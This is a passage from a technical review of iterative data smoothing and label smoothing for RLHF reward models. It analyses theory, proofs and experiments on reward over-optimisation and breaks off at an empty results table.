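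Removing overfitting would not correct a bias that the labels consistently support, or a rule that fits all the data but fails outside them. The reward model that scores answers as 2L would be just as exploitable after any smoothing that preserved its ranking. It is therefore reasonable to expect smoothing to produce a higher peak in true reward, reached after more optimisation, but true reward may still decline after that peak.

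## How iterative data smoothing works

Iterative data smoothing (IDS) alternates between training the reward model on the current labels and moving each label towards the model's prediction. Zhu and colleagues designed IDS as a practical substitute for pessimistic maximum likelihood, which has a strong theoretical guarantee but is hard to apply to neural networks.

### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

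Pessimistic maximum likelihood lowers the reward of an answer when the data contain little evidence about it. In the 2023 paper that introduced it for RLHF, Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. After ordinary training, the method subtracts a margin from each estimate:

(pessimistic reward of a) = (estimated reward of a) − f × √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x).

Here x is the difference between the features of answer a and those of a reference answer. The formula needs a reference because comparisons only provide evidence about gaps between rewards. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests using the most common features in the data as the reference. The matrix Σ measures how much the features differed within the compared pairs, and f shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. If the compared pairs seldom differed in some feature, Σ is small in that direction,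 so its inverse is large and the margin is wide.

If option 1 is the reference in the earlier three-option example, the margin for each other option is a constant divided by the square root of its number of comparisons with option 1. Option 2 has 1,000 such comparisons and option 3 has one, so option 3's margin is about 32 times as wide as option 2's.

The guarantee relies on the margins being wide enough, with high probability, that no answer's pessimistic reward exceeds its true reward. The chosen answer's true reward is then at least its pessimistic reward, which is at least the best answer's pessimistic reward, since the policy chose the answer with the highest pessimistic reward. The best answer's pessimistic reward is at most two margins below its true reward. The policy therefore falls short of the best possible reward by at most twice the best answer's margin.

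This argument requires good coverage of only the best answer. Bad answers can be arbitrarily rare in the data, because a wide margin only makes the policy less likely to choose them. In the four-option problem where ordinary maximum likelihood always falls at least 0.1 short on average, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, apart from a constant factor, no method can improve on the pessimistic rate across all problems with a given level of coverage.

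However, the guarantee requires bounded rewards. Subtracting a finite margin from an infinite reward leaves it infinite, so the method cannot repair the three-option example unless something else limits the rewards first. The limit must also be low, because the factor f is proportional to 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the largest reward the model may give. This expression is about 5 for R = 1 and 150 for R = 5, so the theoretical margins soon become too wide to be useful as R grows.

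Uncertainty is harder to measure in neural networks. Their features change during training, so there is no fixed Σ, and an ordinary reward model doesn't indicate how reliable its scores are. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to estimate this uncertainty. One is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. The other is to estimate a probability distribution for the weights of the last layer alone. With only five models, the first method's variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

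*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) treats the last layer's inputs as fixed features, which makes the problem similar to the linear case. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies a similar lower bound to best-of-n sampling, choosing the answer with the highest pessimistic reward, and proves that the shortfall again shrinks as 1/√n. Pessimism is therefore possible for language models, but it requires an estimate of uncertainty, which IDS does not need.

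### Updating the model, then the labels

Zhu and colleagues give the algorithm as a short loop with two step sizes, α for the model and β for the labels. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient and to the coefficient in the curves of Gao and colleagues.)

1. Set each label y to the recorded hard label, 0 or 1.
2. Update the reward model by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, using the current labels and step size α.
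3. Compute the updated model's probability p that a beats b, and replace each label y with (1 − β)y + βp.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rewards stop changing.

With neural networks, step 2 is a whole epoch of training. The first epoch therefore uses the original hard labels and is identical to ordinary training, so IDS cannot prevent overfitting during that epoch.

Zhu and colleagues used β = 0.7 for their neural networks, which changes the labels quickly. Suppose a labeller chose answer a, but the model gives it only a 0.52 chance of winning. The label falls from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.52, or 0.66. In the next epoch, training on this comparison stops widening the reward gap once the gap reaches 0.68. If the labeller instead rejected an answer that the model gives a 0.9 chance of winning, that answer's label rises from 0 to 0.63, so the smoothed label now favours the rejected answer.

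The table shows how labels would change if the model's predictions stayed the same.

| Recorded label | Model's prediction | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

At β = 0.7, a single update reverses a label of 0 if the prediction is above 0.71, and a label of 1 if the prediction is below 0.29. When β is 0.5 or less, no single update can reverse a label, but several updates together can.

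Reversing a label helps only if the model was right and the labeller was wrong. Wang and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since GPT-4 also rejected most of the labels that their reward models contradicted most strongly. But a reward model can also be confidently and systematically wrong. If it has learned to favour long answers, it will reverse some correct labels in favour of short ones, and the next epoch will train it on its own bias. The loop brings in no new evidence that could correct this.

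Rankings of more than two answers are awkward to smooth. If the developer splits each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, every pair gets its own label and the algorithm works unchanged. A loss that treats the ranking as a whole needs a soft label for every possible order, and nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways. Zhu and colleagues also give a rule that needs less computation because it smooths only the observed ranking, but it does not reduce to the pairwise method when there are two answers. They leave open which version is better.

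### Why rare comparisons lose their influence

In a table of rewards, the gap between two options responds to new labels at a speed of

s = α × (share of the data that compares these two options).

All the labels move at the same speed, β. Zhu and colleagues propose choosing a value of β that is well below s for common pairs and well above s for rare ones.

For a pair that is compared often, the reward gap settles before the labels move much, so the model learns the observed win rate. For a rarely compared pair, the label moves before the gap has grown much. The two rewards start out equal, so the model predicts 0.5 and the label moves towards that value. Once the label and prediction agree, the comparison has no further effect.

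In the three-option example with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the gap between options 1 and 2 has a speed of about 0.1, 100 times that of the labels. The gap between options 1 and 3 has a speed of 0.0001, a tenth that of the labels. On its own, the single comparison would widen this gap by only about s/(2β), or 0.05, before its influence ran out.

To make the argument precise, Zhu and colleagues replace the separate steps with continuous change. Let μ be the share of comparisons that a won against b, d the reward gap and p the predicted probability that a wins. Their equations simplify to

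rate of change of d = s × [μy + (1 − μ)(1 − y) − p]

rate of change of y = β × (p − y),

starting from d = 0 and y = 1. The equations follow one label, y, for each pair: the comparisons that a won have the label y, and those that a lost have the label 1 − y.

Theorem 3.3 concerns a training time T that is long for the reward gap but short for the labels, so that sT is large and βT is at most some small number ε. It states that

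|p − μ| ≤ max( 2(1 − exp(−ε)), exp(−μ(1 − μ)sT) )

at time T, and that y is still at least exp(−ε). The first quantity in the maximum allows for the drift of the labels, and the second for fitting that is not yet complete.

The theorem is correct as stated, although the paper's proof only bounds the square of the error, which is a weaker result. Label drift moves the model's target by at most 1 − exp(−ε). Any error beyond that starts at no more than 1/2 and shrinks at a rate of at least μ(1 − μ)s. The total error is therefore at most (1 − exp(−ε)) + ½ exp(−μ(1 − μ)sT), which is no more than twice the larger term.

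The theorem shows only that p approaches the observed win rate μ, which is close to the true probability for a common pair. The theorem does not cover rare pairs, for which Zhu and colleagues rely on the informal argument about speeds.

### Do the labels eventually forget the data?

According to the same equations, a model that trains for too long loses even what it learned from common pairs. Suppose that a wins 73% of its comparisons with b, that β is 0.001 per step and that the reward gap adjusts almost instantly. The prediction p then always equals μy + (1 − μ)(1 − y). Substituting this into the second equation shows that the distance of y from 1/2 shrinks at a rate of 2(1 − μ)β, or 0.00054 per step. After the fast initial fitting, the prediction at step t is therefore

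p = 0.5 + 0.23 exp(−0.00054t).

| Step | Label y | Predicted chance that a wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after fitting | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

At step 100, the actual error is 0.01, far below the upper bound of 0.19 in Theorem 3.3. By step 5,000, the model barely distinguishes the two options.

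Theorem B.1 extends this to a whole dataset. According to the theorem, with unlimited comparisons of every pair, the algorithm can stop changing the rewards only when they are all equal. If so, IDS would only delay the need to stop training, and the developer would have to stop it after the rewards for common pairs had settled but before the labels for those pairs lost the preferences they recorded.

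This resting point is unique unless μ = 1. Setting both rates of change to zero gives p = y and (1 − μ)(1 − 2y) = 0, so y must be 1/2 when μ ≠ 1. When μ = 1, the label and the prediction can come to rest at any value they share. This case arises whenever a has won every comparison with b, including when they have been compared only once and a won.

A deeper problem with the equations is that their answer depends on which option is called a. Swapping the two names changes μ to 0.27 and raises the decay rate from 0.00054 to 0.00146. The model's predicted probability for the stronger option at step 1,000 is then 0.55 instead of 0.63. The data are the same in both cases, so the equations cannot describe the algorithm exactly.

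The discrepancy comes from the comparisons that *a* lost. In the algorithm, every label moves towards the same prediction p, so at β = 0.7 a label of 0 on a pair with p = 0.9 becomes 0.63. In the equations, a lost comparison has the label 1 − y, which moves towards 1 − p, so the same label would become 0.07. The proof of Theorem B.1 contains the same substitution.

The algorithm as written does not erase what the model has learned. Suppose that a won 73 of 100 comparisons and the model has learned to predict 0.73. The 73 labels of 1 each fall by 0.27β, and the 27 labels of 0 each rise by 0.73β. Both changes total 19.71β, so the average label stays at 0.73 and further training leaves the prediction unchanged. Any set of rewards whose predictions match the current average labels is a fixed point, including rewards very close to the true ones.

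### Where the algorithm comes to rest

A short calculation shows where the algorithm ends up. Let ȳ be the average label of a pair, which starts at μ. The reward gap changes at the rate s(ȳ − p), and the average label at the rate β(p − ȳ). These two rates always have the ratio −s/β, so at every moment

d = (s/β) × (μ − ȳ).

At rest, the average label equals the prediction, which gives

p + (β/s)d = μ.

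For a common pair, β/s is small and p ends close to the observed win rate. For a rare pair, β/s is large, which keeps d close to zero. Zhu and colleagues were aiming for this behaviour, and it does not depend on stopping training at the right time.

The same reasoning works for many options at once, or for a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. If the weights start at zero and the steps are small, IDS follows the same path as ordinary training on the original hard labels with an added penalty:

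(average cross-entropy loss) + (β/2α) × (sum of squared weights).

This penalty, known as weight decay or L2 regularisation, is one of the oldest remedies for overfitting. In the three-option example, the weights are the rewards. The table gives their final values for the same dataset, in which option 3 won its only comparison.

| β/α | Reward of option 1 | Reward of option 2 | Reward of option 3 | Highest-ranked option |
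|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.49 | 3 (wrong) |
| 0.001 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.45 | 3 (wrong) |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | −0.52 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 1 |

Without smoothing, option 3's reward would be infinite. At a ratio of 0.001, the labels change about as fast as option 3's reward, which is still too slow to correct the ranking. At 0.01, the ranking is correct, and the gap between options 1 and 2 is 0.97, close to its true value of 1. Smoothing has also reversed the single wrong label, which now gives option 1 a 60% chance of beating option 3. With faster labels, the ranking stays correct, but the gap between options 1 and 2 shrinks to 0.80 and then to 0.31.

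No single comparison can move a reward by more than α/(βn) in total, however long training lasts. In the three-option example with β/α = 0.01, the limit is 0.1. The limit shrinks as the dataset grows, so rare labels have less effect in larger datasets.

IDS, like early stopping, leaves the estimated reward of a rarely compared answer near its starting value. Pessimistic maximum likelihood would lower that estimate, so IDS is not truly pessimistic.

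This calculation does not apply exactly to IDS with neural networks, because the features change, the weights start from a trained language model and β = 0.7 is not a small step. Adding up the weight each recorded choice receives is more informative. At β = 0.7, that weight is 100% in the first epoch, 30% in the second, 9% in the third and so on. The total is 1/0.7, or about 1.4 epochs of training on the hard label, which is close to when developers usually stop. In later epochs, the model trains almost entirely on its own earlier predictions.

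In this respect IDS resembles a gradual form of early stopping, so the fair comparison is with ordinary training stopped at its best checkpoint rather than after many epochs. IDS may also benefit from a stopping rule, since a network can memorise a wrong label during the first epoch and then reproduce it in the predictions used to update the labels. Zhu and colleagues found it useful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of labels could harm the model.

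### Weighting comparisons by confidence

An appendix to the paper describes a second version of IDS, which keeps the hard labels and changes how much each comparison counts. Every comparison has a confidence c, which starts at 1 and moves towards the model's predicted probability that the first-listed answer wins, at a rate set by β. The comparison's loss is multiplied by 2c − 1, or by zero if c is below 1/2. A confidence of 0.73 gives a weight of 0.46, and a confidence of 0.5 removes the comparison from training.

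This version has a better theoretical limit. The second part of Theorem B.1 shows that, with unlimited data, the true rewards are a resting point. There, the effects of each pair's wins and losses on the rewards cancel, even after both are multiplied by the same weight. The model also stops learning if all the rewards are equal and every confidence has fallen to 1/2, because every weight is then zero.

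In preliminary experiments, the second version did worse than the first and still overfitted. Zhu and colleagues take this as a hint that results for unlimited data may not apply well when a model has many parameters and is trained on few comparisons.

The order of the answers may be another reason. The proof requires every comparison of a pair to have the same weight, whichever answer won. But many preference datasets list the chosen answer first, so c becomes the model's confidence in the recorded choice. Suppose a beats b 73% of the time. The comparisons that a won would keep a weight of about 0.46, but the model's confidence in those that b won would fall towards 0.27, giving them a weight of zero. Only a's wins would then affect training, and they would widen the reward gap without limit. If the experiments used data in this form, the weights would have made overconfidence worse even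 for well-covered pairs.

### The likeness to self-distillation

Training a model on its own predictions predates IDS. In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns from the soft predictions of another (the teacher), and in self-distillation the two have the same architecture. The student often does better than its teacher on new data, even though it has received no new information. Zhu and colleagues cite this literature as a reason to expect soft labels to help, and note that IDS keeps updating one model, whereas distillation usually trains a new one.

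In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) use an even more similar method for image classification. They update each label with the same moving average of predictions, normally with β = 0.1. They also weight each image by the largest probability in its current label, much as the second version of IDS weights comparisons by confidence. They use a moving average because, as in IDS, it can eventually replace a wrong label entirely, whereas a fixed mixture of the original label and the prediction always keeps part of it.

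With 40% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 image dataset corrupted at random, their method reached 92.6% test accuracy, compared with 81.8% for ordinary training with early stopping. So updating labels can give much higher accuracy than early stopping, at least for images.

Two differences make the result hard to carry over to reward models. Huang and colleagues left the labels unchanged for the first 60 epochs by default, so that the predictions would be reliable before they influenced the labels. IDS changes the labels after the first epoch, so it relies on much earlier predictions. The image classifier was also more accurate than its labels. At its best, an ordinary network identified the true class of about 80% of the training images, while only 60% of the labels were clean.

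Reward models probably have no such advantage. Suppose that labellers pick the better answer 84% of the time, the rough estimate given earlier for InstructGPT, and that a reward model agrees with 70% of their choices. If their mistakes are independent, the reward model is right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than the labels it is correcting. Combining the two can still be more accurate than using either alone, but the case for replacing the labels entirely is weaker.

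Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) explain why self-distillation helps and why it can go too far in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. They studied regression with an explicit penalty on complicated functions. The predictions can be split into independent patterns, and each round of training multiplies a pattern by g/(g + c), where g measures how strongly the training data and the penalty together favour the pattern and c is the strength of the penalty. With c fixed at 1, a pattern with g = 9 keeps 90% of its size in each round and one with g = 1 keeps 50%. After three rounds, they retain 73% and 12.5% of their original size, so the weak patterns, which are more likely to be noise, disappear first. But after twenty rounds even the strong pattern is down to 12%, and Mobahi and colleagues prove that the solution eventually collapses to zero.

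Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, reach a similar conclusion for classification. In their analysis, self-distillation averages the labels of examples with similar features. A few rounds correct wrong labels when most similar examples are labelled correctly, but further rounds also blur the differences between classes. They found that when many labels are wrong, a single round works better if the student learns only which two classes the teacher gives the highest probability. This refinement doesn't help with preferences, because a comparison has only two possible outcomes.

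The averaging suggests how IDS could correct a wrong preference label. If most labellers preferred the more accurate of two similar answers, the model will predict the same preference for a new pair, and the smoothed label will move towards that prediction. If a comparison is isolated, the model has no similar examples to learn from, so the label depends on whatever the model happens to predict.

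Eventual collapse is less of a concern for IDS than for self-distillation, where each round fits a new student to the teacher's predictions under a penalty that shrinks them further. IDS keeps the same model and adds no penalty of its own, so training stops when the labels and predictions agree. Any errors left at that point become permanent because the labels now contain the same errors.

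## What the experiments on iterative data smoothing found

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's loss kept falling with IDS but rose with ordinary training. Policies trained on the smoothed rewards also kept improving, while other policies got worse. The evidence comes from one bandit simulation and two preference datasets, all with small models and simulated labels.

### A simulation with 60 comparisons

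The simulation extended the earlier three-option example to 10 and then 20 options, with only 60 comparisons each. Option 1 was the best, and some options seldom appeared in the data. Zhu and colleagues trained a table of rewards for 150 epochs in three ways: by ordinary maximum likelihood, by pessimistic maximum likelihood, and by IDS with α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. They then calculated the optimal policy for a range of KL penalties, starting from a policy that chose every option equally often.

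The expected loss on new comparisons eventually rose with ordinary and pessimistic training, but with IDS it fell and then levelled off. As the KL penalty weakened, the true reward of the IDS policy approached the maximum of 1, while that of the other two policies declined.

The guarantee for pessimistic training requires bounded rewards, but rewards in the simulation were unbounded, so the comparison is not a fair test of pessimism. Zhu and colleagues suggest that pessimistic training failed for this reason.

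The experiment used only one random seed. The paper's stated reason is that the curves depend heavily on which comparisons are drawn, but that is a reason to run many seeds. Still, a rough calculation suggests that the result was not due to chance. The paper does not state how the 60 comparisons were divided among the options. If each rare option is compared with option 1 once on average, as in the theorem behind the example, at least one rare option wins all its comparisons in about 60% of datasets with 10 options and almost 90% of those with 20. Full training gives that option an infinite reward. Under IDS, a single comparison can move a reward by at most α/(βn), or 0.17, while option 1 typically ends near 0.5. IDS should therefore rank option 1 first in most datasets of this kind.

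This calculation assumes that the labels changed after every training step. If they changed only once per epoch, 150 updates at β = 0.001 would move them only 14% of the way to a fixed prediction, which is probably too little to explain the difference between the methods.

### Reward models trained on simulated preferences

For the first language-model experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human labels in Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. A 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same dataset, served as the gold model and relabelled every pair according to the Bradley-Terry model, apparently by drawing each label at random from the predicted probability. The researchers then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels for four or five epochs.

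With ordinary training, the loss on unseen comparisons began to rise after one to two epochs. With IDS at β = 0.7, the loss kept falling until it converged. Accuracy also dropped noticeably under ordinary training, so the extra epochs worsened the model's ranking as well as making it overconfident. This fits the earlier conjecture that repeating the data harms ranking when many labels are wrong.

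None of the reward models got much above 66% accuracy, but this may be mostly due to randomness in the labels. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels from a different gold model, even a perfect ranking would have matched only 66.4% of them. If the labels here were similarly noisy, the best reward models could not have been much more accurate.

Larger reward models gained more from the epochs after the first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models' predictions make more accurate labels. If so, IDS could work even better at the sizes developers use today, but the largest model they tested had only 3 billion parameters.

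The loss curves are harder to interpret because the researchers restored the best checkpoint after each epoch. This undid any epoch that made the model worse, which helps keep the loss falling whatever the labels are. They do not state whether they did the same in ordinary training. They chose checkpoints on a validation set and plotted the loss on a separate test set, so the curves do not simply reflect selection on the test data.

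### The policies trained on those rewards

The policy experiment matters more because a lower loss does not guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against a reward model from each method, then scored its answers with the gold model. The gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model, but was still rising with the IDS reward model when training ended at about 10,000 steps.

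The experiments used the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss for both methods. The ordinary reward model therefore already had the benefit of early stopping, which makes the result considerably stronger than a comparison with an overtrained model. IDS uses the original hard labels throughout its first epoch, so its advantage must come from what the model learned afterwards.

The same choice of checkpoint complicates the paper's account of over-optimisation. Stopping the ordinary reward model before its validation loss rose kept it from overfitting in the usual sense, but did not keep the policy from exploiting it. If IDS did prevent over-optimisation, it must have corrected errors that barely affect the validation loss, such as extreme scores for rare kinds of answer.

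The results on the second dataset, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, support the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues used the same settings and trained the policies for about 25,000 steps.

| | Anthropic's comparisons | Summarisation comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen comparisons | rose under ordinary training, fell under IDS | small difference |
| Accuracy under ordinary training | fell noticeably | no significant fall |
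| Gold reward of the policy | fell under ordinary training, rose under IDS | clearly higher under IDS |

On the summaries, two reward models that performed almost the same on held-out comparisons produced policies of clearly different quality. IDS would have this effect if it mainly corrects the scores of rarely compared answers, but the difference could also be due to chance. In the ensemble experiments described earlier, chance differences between otherwise identical reward models were enough to decide whether a policy over-optimised, and Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs for their language-model experiments. The difference appeared on two datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but two pairs of policies are still very few.

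### Did the IDS policy move as far?

Zhu and colleagues plotted the gold reward of the language-model policies against training steps, not KL divergence. On such a plot, a policy that moves more slowly can look resistant to over-optimisation because its gold reward has not yet peaked. If smoothing shrank the differences between the scores, for example, it may have weakened the training signal. Plotting the same runs against KL divergence would show whether IDS gave more true reward for the same amount of optimisation. A longer run would show whether its gold reward eventually fell too.

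The training settings also did little to restrain the policy. The KL coefficient was 0.001, so moving 100 nats from the reference policy reduced the reward by only 0.1 points. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their PPO experiments, although the two figures are hard to compare directly because the reward scales differ. PPO's limit on the size of each update was also weak, unless the listed clip range of 2, ten times the usual 0.2, is a misprint.

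IDS did well under weak restraint, which is a demanding test of the reward model. But a developer would normally use a heavier penalty or stop training earlier, and either could narrow the gap between the two methods. In the published curves, the ordinary policy's final checkpoint was worse than its best one. The paper doesn't report how much higher the IDS policy peaked, which is the comparison that matters to a developer who can pick the best checkpoint.

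### How well the set-up matches the theory and real labels

The simulation's step sizes suit the argument about two speeds. If the labels move after every step, a pair's reward gap and its labels move equally fast when the pair makes up 10% of the data, or 6 of the 60 comparisons. The gap moves faster than the labels for more common pairs and slower for rarer ones.

The language-model experiments fall outside the conditions of Theorem 3.3, which requires β times the training time to be much less than 1. At β = 0.7 per epoch, the product reaches 0.7 after a single update. The theorem's bound on the error in the predicted probability is then at least 2 × (1 − exp(−0.7)), or 1.01. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem provides no guarantee for these experiments.

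The informal idea may still hold. During the first epoch, a common pattern appears in hundreds of batches and a rare one in perhaps a single batch. If one pass is enough to learn the common patterns but not to memorise the rare comparisons, then moving the labels most of the way to the predictions would keep the common patterns and discard much of the information in the rare comparisons. Whether this happens depends on the learning rate, the model and the dataset, and has to be tested. Zhu and colleagues report only one value of β for language models, so their results don't show how sensitive IDS is to it.

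The simulated labels are a favourable case for IDS. If the researchers drew them at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, the gold model's ranking was right by definition and the label errors were independent of one another, so averaging over similar comparisons can remove them. Human labellers also share biases, which IDS can reinforce. The experiments do not test this, because they include no human judgements of the final policies and no external benchmark.

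### The missing controls

IDS softens the labels, makes them depend on the model's predictions, updates them repeatedly and, in practice, restores the best checkpoint after each epoch. The paper compares all these changes together with ordinary training, so its results don't show which of them caused the improvement. A few more runs would help separate their effects.

| Missing control | Question it would answer |
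|---|---|
| Constant label smoothing | Do the soft labels need to depend on the model's predictions? |
| A penalty on distance from the starting weights | Does IDS do more than ordinary regularisation? |
| A single update of the labels | Is repeated updating necessary? |
| Ordinary training with the best checkpoint restored each epoch | How much does restoration contribute? |
| Training on the gold model's exact probabilities | How much of the problem comes from random labels? |
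| Several random seeds | Could the difference be due to chance? |

Constant label smoothing is the most obvious omission. It replaces every label of 1 with, say, 0.9 and every label of 0 with 0.1. This keeps all the rewards in the three-option example finite, but option 3 would still lead option 1 by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points, after winning their only comparison. IDS can correct that ranking when β is large enough. If IDS helps by discounting rare comparisons, it should therefore produce better policies than constant smoothing, and the experiment would be easy to run.

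*GRAM* (2025), a later paper whose reward models are first trained to compare answers on a larger body of data, describes constant smoothing as critical to its results. It also shows that the smoothed loss equals the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a regularisation term. Some of the benefit of IDS could therefore come from softening the labels alone, which is why the control matters.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran the corresponding control for a different task, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model learned to use tools by imitating examples. It tested five strengths of uniform smoothing, from 0.03 to 0.20. The best improved accuracy by about three percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, and some made it worse. Soft targets that depended on the model and the context did better than all of them. This supports the idea behind IDS but may not carry over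 to preferences, because a soft preference label is a single number, whereas a soft target for the next word can show which of thousands of alternatives are plausible.

### Independent tests and adoption

As of December 2026, nearly three years after the preprint, there appears to be no published replication of IDS, no independent comparison that uses it as a baseline, and no released reward model trained with it. A paper on noisy preference labels could have included IDS as a baseline, but the evidence for the method still comes almost entirely from the original experiments.

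Two papers study related methods but do not test IDS itself. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) also updates preference labels during training, but it trains the policy directly on comparisons and compares its method with others that do the same. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) refines noisy labels in stages for reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Its labels come from sampled solutions instead of human comparisons, so its results give little indication of how IDS would perform in ordinary RLHF.

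Lack of adoption is weak evidence that a method fails, since developers may never have tried it or may not disclose that they use it. They can also simply stop training early, and some have found ordinary training less fragile than the one-epoch rule implies. Malik and colleagues used the standard Bradley-Terry loss for all the reward models they trained for RewardBench 2, including those trained successfully for two epochs. But those results concern benchmark accuracy and moderate optimisation, while IDS showed its clearest advantage when a policy optimised the reward for thousands of steps with almost no penalty.

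## Other ways of softening preference labels

Iterative data smoothing moves each label towards the model's own prediction. The simplest alternative softens every label by the same amount. Others use a vote among several reward models, a separate teacher model or the policy's starting point to set how much each label is trusted. The methods differ most in how they treat a comparison that has little support from the rest of the data.

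### The same amount for every label

Constant label smoothing replaces every label of 1 with 1 − e and every label of 0 with e, where e is a small number such as 0.1. Let d be the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) be the Bradley-Terry probability that it wins. The loss on one comparison is then

−(1 − e) log σ(d) − e log σ(−d).

Because σ(−d) equals exp(−d) × σ(d), its logarithm is log σ(d) − d. Substituting this gives

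−log σ(d) + e × d.

The first term is the usual loss on a hard label, and the second is a penalty of e times the reward gap d. The slope of their sum is σ(d) − (1 − e), which is zero when the predicted probability is 1 − e. The loss is therefore lowest at a gap of log((1 − e)/e), which is 4.6 for e = 0.01, 2.9 for e = 0.05, 2.2 for e = 0.1 and 1.4 for e = 0.2.

Smoothing reduces each comparison's gradient on the reward difference by the same amount, e. With e = 0.1, the gradient's size falls from 0.15 to 0.05 when the model gives the recorded winner an 85% chance, but only from 0.90 to 0.80 when it gives the recorded winner a 10% chance. Mislabelled pairs are often like the second case, so constant smoothing limits overconfidence much more than it protects against wrong labels.

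In the three-option example, constant smoothing with e = 0.1 reduces the well-supported gap between options 1 and 2 from 1.00 to 0.78, while option 3 still leads option 1 by 2.2. A policy that starts with equal probabilities and optimises this reward at λ = 1 chooses option 3 86% of the time. Unlike IDS with a suitable step size, constant smoothing leaves the wrong ranking in place. It is still an improvement, because option 3's lead is no longer infinite and a KL penalty can restrain the policy.

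Constant smoothing is not the right correction for reversed labels either. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer answer a, but one label in ten is reversed at random. Answer a then wins 82% of the recorded comparisons, and smoothing with e = 0.1 lowers this to 76%. To recover the true 90%, a developer would have to subtract e from the recorded share and divide the result by 1 − 2e, which moves the share away from 50%. But this correction turns a single label of 1 into 1.125, which no predicted probability can reach, so it would widen the reward gap for a rarely compared pair even faster than a hard label does. Constant smoothing limits the estimates for rare pairs but makes those for common pairs somewhat wrong.

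### What constant smoothing gained in practice

Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning makes the confidence of open language models much less reliable, and used label smoothing as a practical remedy. For preferences, the most detailed evidence comes from *GRAM*, whose reward model reads both answers at once and outputs the letter A or B. The algebra above applies unchanged if d is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two letters.

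The model first learns to write pairs of answers to prompts, using 400,000 examples without their preference labels. It then learns to predict the labels, with e = 0.1. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with and without each component.

| First stage | Smoothing | Accuracy on pairs from the training source | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | 65.3% | 78.8% |
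| no | ordinary | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| no | between A and B only | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| yes | none | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| yes | ordinary | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| yes | between A and B only | 70.6% | 83.6% |

The ordinary version presumably spreads the probability e over the model's whole vocabulary, which teaches the model to expect irrelevant words. Restricting the smoothing to the two letters worked better in every comparison. It raised RewardBench accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, whether or not the model had gone through the first stage, which added more than 3 points. These figures suggest that smoothing was useful but less important than the first stage, although the paper calls it critical. The test set from the training source has only 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy in that column has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

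The amount of smoothing also mattered. For an 8-billion-parameter model, RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1% with e = 0.1 and fell at larger values. On pairs from the training source, the best reported accuracy was 71.9%, at about e = 0.01. If this difference in the best e is real, a developer who tunes e on held-out comparisons may choose too little smoothing for the unfamiliar answers a policy will later produce.

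In *GRAM*, ordinary smoothing raised the RewardBench accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained without the first stage from 80.0% to 80.7%. After PPO against these two reward models, with GPT-4 as judge, the policy's win rate was 6.8% without smoothing and 8.8% with it, or 5.8% and 7.9% after correcting for answer length. A small gain in accuracy thus accompanied a relative improvement of about a third in the policy's win rate, much like the IDS results on summaries. The paper gives no error margins for these win rates. The full method reached a win rate of 12.6%.

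Constant smoothing gives less consistent results when applied to DPO, a combination known as conservative DPO. Rashidinejad and Tian compared DPO with conservative DPO in four set-ups, all with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. In two, they trained on existing pairs of answers from HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). In the other two, they took prompts from the same collections, sampled five or ten new answers per prompt from the initial model, and used a reward model to select the best and worst. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 models on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard.

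| Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, smoothed DPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, smoothed DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
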